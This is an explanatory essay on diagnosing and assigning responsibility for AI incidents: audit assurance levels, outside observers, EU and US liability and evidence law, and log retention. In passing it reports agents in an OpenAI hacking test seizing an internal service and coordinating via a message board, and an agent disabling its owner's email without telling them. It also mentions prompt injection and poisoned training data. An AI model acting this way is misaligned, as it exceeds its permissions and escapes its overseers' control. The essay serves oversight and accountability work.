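*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company deserves. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from conclusions mostly about a particular system to examining the whole organisation.

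| Level | What it offers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More assurance than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
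| AAL-4 | Enough assurance to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help readers of the observer's report judge how strong its findings are. "No sign of poisoned training data" is a much stronger finding if the observer could rule out a substitution than if the supplier chose the data that the observer saw. Wijk and colleagues saw far more than most outsiders do, but they still had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, which is well short of AAL-4.

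Brundage and colleagues also want audits to continue after the first report, because a finding can become misleading within days. They propose periodic thorough reviews, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, if the observer clears the assistant's weights and the supplier installs a new version the next day, the clearance should expire with the installation.

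The observer would need to receive hashes, settings and access logs directly from the systems that produce them. It would also need to notice when a record stops arriving, since a gap could mean either that nothing happened or that logging failed. Observing agents that run for days could be expensive. The investigators at OpenAI spent roughly $300 on model use per transcript. Observing short conversations with financial clients would cost much less.

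Someone also has to act on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that OpenAI failed to act on. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in an ExploitGym test and saw that they were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It paused its cyber tests but resumed them on 7 July. An outside observer that could alert senior managers directly might have prompted a longer pause. Or it might have made the same mistake, because suspicious network activity is less surprising in a hacking test.

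### Who watches the observer

An observer usually needs less trust than the system it watches. The firm's assistant can move clients' money, while a passive observer can only write a report. A mistaken report can do harm, but someone has the chance to check it first. If every observer needed as much trust as the system below it, the firm would need a second observer to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

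Checking a finding is often easier than reaching it. An observer might search a million log entries to find one unauthorised edit, but a person can look up that entry in a minute. A finding that no breach occurred is harder to check, because the person would have to repeat the search. The firm can instead test the observer with staged breaches and count how many it misses. It can also have two observers test each other, which avoids an endless chain of observers checking observers.

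A second observer is worth having only if it doesn't share the first one's flaws, so a different model, a different source of records or a person would help more than another copy of the first. People, not another observer, found the ten silent failures of the observer Wu built.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for the AI industry, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Somebody would have to oversee it too, but it would answer to the public through the government and wouldn't need to diagnose each incident itself.

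How much checking is enough depends on what the firm will do with the diagnosis. Restoring last week's documents takes little effort, so one observer with a known error rate may be enough. Before accusing an employee of sabotage, the firm should want evidence from a source the observer doesn't control. Even several observers may not be enough against an attacker skilled enough to study them all and find their common weakness. The objection is right that no chain of observers can provide certainty, but the firm can decide whether to delete a document without it.

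### Access, confidentiality and a new way in

An observer that keeps its own copy of every record holds clients' financial details, the firm's passwords and perhaps the supplier's trade secrets. A thief who couldn't get into the firm might steal all of this from the observer. An intruder might also use the observer's connection to get into the firm's systems.

Some of the risk is easy to remove. A passive observer only needs to read records, so the firm can send copies over a one-way connection. The firm can also remove passwords from the logs before sending them and delete old copies on a schedule. The supplier has little reason to withhold hashes of the weights, because the hashes reveal almost nothing about the weights themselves.

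Other protections make the observer less independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share. On-site reading worked reasonably well for the investigators at OpenAI. A summary is riskier, especially if the audited company runs the model that writes it, because the auditor would depend on that company for both the records and their interpretation. The auditor should at least be able to pick random passages and check them against the originals.

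The observer's own model also needs protection from interference. The filters that stopped Hugging Face from using commercial models also hindered Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without the filters for cyber work. A less cooperative company could have slowed an investigation of itself by refusing. An observer can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did. This also keeps stolen credentials in the evidence from reaching another company. But a model that will analyse attacks may also help carry them out, so the observer has to guard it.

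The firm and the supplier should agree on access before anything goes wrong. OpenAI and its outside investigators reached their agreement on 29 July, eight days after the public announcement and sixteen days after the attack ended. After a similar delay at the financial firm, the text that the assistant read could have been long gone. Under a workable arrangement, the observer would save short-lived records from the first day, while the supplier would keep the weights and training data on its own premises. The contract would specify which events entitle the observer to examine the weights and data there, and how soon.

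## What a diagnosis is worth in assigning responsibility

A diagnosis identifies what caused the harm, but it does not settle who is responsible. A developer may be responsible for harm caused by a breach, even though it was also a victim, and may not be to blame for harm caused by a training fault.

Suppose an email with a hidden instruction makes the financial assistant reveal a client's holdings. The attacker is to blame, but the supplier shares the blame if it knew about such emails for a year and never released its fix. So does the firm if it let the assistant open every client's file when the assistant needed only one.

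A training fault, by contrast, may leave nobody morally to blame. Before Betley and colleagues published their results in 2025, few developers would have expected examples of insecure code to make a model hostile in unrelated conversations. A developer that caused this by accident in 2023 could fairly claim to have taken reasonable care, but one that did so in 2026 without testing for it would have a much weaker excuse, even though the cause would be the same. An observer should therefore record what each party knew and when, such as the date a warning arrived or a fix became available.

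Responsibility also depends on who was able to act. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, argues that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. A supervisor at the firm who sees only the assistant's final answers lacks that information. Blaming her because she signed the approval form would be unfair and wouldn't prevent the next incident.

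Even when the cause of a failure is well documented, it can be unclear who is responsible. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its email entirely, without the owner's knowledge. The researchers had logs of the conversations, so there is little doubt about what happened. They still asked whether the blame lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model. They concluded that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under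 current designs".

The request was a breach and the loose permissions were an operational fault under the definitions used here, but those labels don't determine what each party owes the others. The agents had unusually few restrictions, so the case doesn't show how often this problem would arise in business. Companies can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance who maintains which controls.

### The cheaper cause

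The firm would rather the fault lay in the supplier's weights than in its own documents, and the supplier would prefer the reverse. The firm's preference between an attack and a model error also depends on which would cost it less. Admitting an attack may oblige it to notify its clients and regulators, while a model error might require only an apology. But if its insurance covers attacks and excludes faulty products, the firm will prefer a diagnosis of attack.

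A company can bias a diagnosis without lying, by ending its investigation once it finds a cause that would cost it little, or by looking less hard for an expensive one. An outside observer helps because it has no reason to stop early, provided its contract requires it to examine every candidate cause.

Deliberate misreporting is harder to deter. Suppose the supplier knows that its training was at fault. Admitting this will cost it $10 million, while blaming an attacker will cost $1 million. If an outside observer then contradicts it, the supplier will owe the full $10 million plus a penalty of P million. With a chance q of being contradicted, the expected cost of the false report, in millions, is

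(1 − q) × 1 + q × (10 + P) = 1 + q × (9 + P)

Honesty is cheaper if the expected cost of a false report is more than $10 million. This requires q, the probability that the observer contradicts a false report, to be greater than 9/(9 + P), where P is the penalty in millions of dollars. With no penalty, q would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so a false report never costs more than the truth, however good the observer is. The observer needs to contradict more than half of false reports if the penalty is $9 million, and more than a quarter if it is $27 million.

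An outside finding therefore changes the incentive only if being contradicted has consequences, such as higher damages or lost customers. A verdict of "undetermined" doesn't contradict anyone, so a supplier can lower q by keeping poor records. The penalty should also spare honest early mistakes, or companies will explain nothing until the observer has finished. One way to do this is to let them label a first account provisional and correct it later.

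### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, without the injured person having to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original date, 9 December. A correction in May 2026 changed the date because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products marketed before 9 December, so a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither law.

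The new directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But it probably wouldn't help the clients in the financial case, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not money lost on a bad investment. The clients would have to rely on other law, such as contract law.

An assistant that controls a home's heating might read an email with a hidden instruction and switch the heating off in January, causing the pipes to freeze and burst. If the assistant was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the homeowner by blaming the attacker, because the directive rules out a reduction when a third party's act contributed to the damage.

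The assistant is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A breach can therefore expose the defect that makes the manufacturer liable. But a successful attack doesn't prove a defect, since no product can resist every attack. The existence of a better product doesn't prove one either. An observer could usefully report that five rival assistants would have ignored the email, but the homeowner would also have to show that people were entitled to expect the same of this one.

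A manufacturer can argue that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still update its assistant will therefore rarely benefit from it. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is the closest thing in the directive to an excuse for an unforeseeable training fault, but the manufacturer's own ignorance isn't enough, and member states can remove the defence under certain conditions.

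The homeowner normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, depending on which she has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

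The homeowner might therefore win without anyone finding out whether the email or the training was more to blame. The diagnosis would matter more to the companies. If the model's supplier and the assistant's manufacturer are both liable, she can recover the whole loss from either, and the one that pays can then pursue the other. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the manufacturer's design or instructions, so the two might argue over a badly written system prompt.

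The duty to disclose covers only evidence that a company has. A company that never kept logs has nothing to withhold, so the duty may weaken the incentive to keep them.

### Logging and incident reports in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses missing logs directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that investigators can reconstruct how they worked. Article 19 deals with keeping the logs, generally for at least six months. Under Article 26, an operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. The provider is the company that supplies the AI system, and it may not have trained the model. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and the operator takes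 over this duty if it can't reach the provider.

Article 73 also restricts active observers. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the incident's cause. An observer that tests a saved copy avoids this problem.

These duties aren't yet in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

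The financial assistant might not be covered even then. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a financial agent is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, whereas investment advice falls under MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services. The firm would be wise to put its logging requirements in the contract with its supplier instead of relying on the Act.

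Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right generally expires ten years after the product went on sale. A company could keep its logs for the required minimum and still have deleted everything useful before a claim arrives.

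### Two proposals for assigning liability

American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design, and the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. If every bottle is too thin, the defect is in the design, and the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

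In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law can deal with AI after some adjustments, and that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If they did, a homeowner with burst pipes wouldn't have to explain how the developer should have trained the model. Evidence tracing the behaviour to inadequate data would do much to decide the case.

The comparison isn't exact, as Herbosch acknowledges. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in them looks more like a design defect, such as thin glass, than a manufacturing defect, such as a crack. Calling training data "inadequate" also requires a standard, since no dataset covers everything. Poisoned data fits the idea of a manufacturing defect better, because it is like a contaminated ingredient that the developer never meant to use. On that reasoning, a developer might be liable when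 an attacker poisons its data, however careful it was, but might be able to defend an honest misjudgment about which data to collect. This is roughly the reverse of the assumption that a breach clears the developer.

Herbosch also compares uncertain causation in AI with medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved a particular patient. If a flaw raises the share of users who suffer some harm from 1% to 1.5%, a third of the harmed users would otherwise have been fine, but nobody can tell which ones. If each has to prove that the flaw more likely than not caused the harm, they will all lose. Some American courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. A similar rule here would compensate each harmed user for a third of their loss.

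In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry more about gaps in the law. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was too general to make the user clearly liable. Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals serves as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety controls as a proxy for the care someone took. A causal graph then helps a court divide culpability among developers, those who fine-tuned the model, operators and users.

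Safety controls are probably the most reliable of these three signs, because people choose them and an observer can check whether they were in place. A model's apparent goals are less reliable evidence of human intent, because the models that learned hostility from insecure code seemed to pursue goals that nobody had trained them to pursue. A court could use the graph to see which choices contributed to the harm, but to divide culpability it would still have to judge what each party ought to have done.

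### Whether a court would accept the finding

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal judges several factors for deciding whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. They include whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether specialists generally accept it. The factors are a guide, so failing one doesn't automatically exclude the evidence.

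The firm can stage breaches and training faults on a copy of its system and see whether the observer tells them apart. The tests should resemble the case in dispute. EX-RAY's results with pictures of birds would be weak evidence about a financial assistant, and the agent failures that Raj and colleagues studied involved no attacker.

**Error rate.** Suppose the observer wrongly reports a breach in 4 of 200 staged training faults. That is 2%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If the observer catches 90% of breaches and 5% of such incidents are breaches, the range makes a large difference:

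| True rate of false accusations | Probability that an accusation is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 49% |

A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so on this evidence alone the accusation might succeed or fail. With 40 errors in 2,000 tests, the probability that the accusation is true would be between about 64% and 77%, which is above half. The observer's developers should therefore run thousands of tests before a dispute rather than a few dozen after it begins.

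Publishing the method lets other specialists find its mistakes, but it also helps attackers practise against it. The observer's developers could publish the general method and test results, and give the other side's expert supervised access to the exact model. However, the National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that makers of such tools are reluctant to reveal methods that took years to develop.

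The observer's weakest point is its acceptance among specialists, since even Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that AI forensics lacks mature standards and trained investigators. Some of the steps are well established, such as comparing hashes, which few specialists would object to. Many might object, though, to a language model's ranking of possible causes.

The firm can often avoid the problem by using the observer to find evidence that a human expert then verifies. If the observer finds an unauthorised edit, the expert can testify about the edit itself, and the observer's error rate hardly matters. The firm gains much less if the expert merely repeats the observer's opinion, because Rule 702, the rule on expert evidence, also applies to the AI tools that experts rely on.

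### The unfinished rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if a technician who knows nothing about the observer just reads its answer to the jury. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

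Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025. Critics quoted in the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* objected that the rule could cover ordinary evidence such as location data, and that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants.

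In May 2026, the committee responsible chose not to advance the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft, which covers only AI and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Some of the questions for judges in the draft's explanatory note suit an observer well. Judges would consider whether the observer's tests resembled the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of its developer have had access to it.

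Furman also raises the concern that nobody can cross-examine a machine. The other side could do something similar with an observer by running it again on altered records. Unlike a human witness, the observer can start again with no memory of its first answer. If the new run still implicates the same employee without the log entry that supposedly incriminated him, the accusation is worth little.

The rule's future is doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard from expert panels on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing"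 the judiciary's AI rules. For now, a party could try to present an observer's finding without an expert, but a judge who shares the committee's concerns might not accept it.

### What the report should contain

Suppose, as in the earlier replay example, that an outsider added a false product sheet and the model was too ready to believe it. A useful report might include these entries (the details are invented):

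| Part of the report | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Advice favouring the product, 4 to 29 May. The transaction has a separate finding. |
| Where the causes were | The false sheet and the model's weak checking of product claims, together. Harmful advice in 30% of replays with both, and in 1 to 2% without one or the other. High confidence. |
| Authority | An outside account added the sheet without permission: high confidence. Whether anyone planted the model's weakness: undetermined. |
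| Competing causes | Prompt injection by email: unlikely, but not excluded. |
| Missing records | No fine-tuning data from the supplier. No email text for 40% of conversations. |
| Observer's error rate | In staged tests, missed 20 of 200 breaches and wrongly reported a breach in 4 of 200 training faults. |
| What would change the finding | Planted examples in the fine-tuning data would make the model's weakness a breach as well. |

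The report should state which cause each missing record might have revealed. If emails are missing, for example, it should say that prompt injection remains a possible cause, because a judge can learn very little from a note that the logs are incomplete. The error rate should be measured on the same version of the observer that investigated the case, since an update could change it.

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version of the financial case, the firm files an incident report that grades each claim separately according to the investigator's access. Grading claims separately is sensible, but access is only a rough guide to the right grade. For example, a client who has only a saved transcript can prove with little doubt what the assistant told her.

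The report shouldn't assign blame, because blame depends on contracts and standards of care that the observer has no special ability to judge. It should include the facts needed to assign blame, such as whether anyone at the firm reviewed new documents and when the supplier first heard that its model treated false documents as true. The firm and the supplier should receive the report at the same time, so that neither can release only the parts that favor it.

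### The privacy cost of keeping records

Every part of such a report depends on records, many of which contain other people's confidential information. At 100 conversations a day, six months of full records would cover about 18,000 conversations. If the assistant steers 1 client in 500, about 36 of those conversations would be harmful. The firm would be storing the financial details of hundreds of unaffected clients for each conversation that shows the problem.

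Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox of traceability, in which the logs that make an AI system accountable can also become a form of surveillance. In their example, a medical agent needs an audit trail in case it makes a catastrophic error, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. Someone could also take records collected for safety and use them for another purpose. The workshop's suggestions include layered records, limits on who can open them, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence.

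The firm could keep hashes, settings and access logs for years, since they reveal relatively little about clients, but keep the full text of conversations for only a few months. If an alarm sounds, the firm could keep the suspicious conversations for longer, along with a random sample of ordinary ones, because it couldn't work out how common the harm was from the suspicious ones alone. This plan still fails if the steering goes unnoticed until the firm has deleted the text, so the retention period should depend on how quickly the firm usually discovers problems.

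Clients could hold some of the evidence. The firm would give each client a copy of her conversation and keep only its hash, calculated with a random number added so that nobody could identify a short message by guessing. In a dispute years later, she could choose to produce her copy, and the hash would show whether she had changed it. But her copy wouldn't include the system prompt or the documents the assistant had retrieved. The firm would need to keep old versions of those, which is easier to justify because they usually contain much less about any one client.
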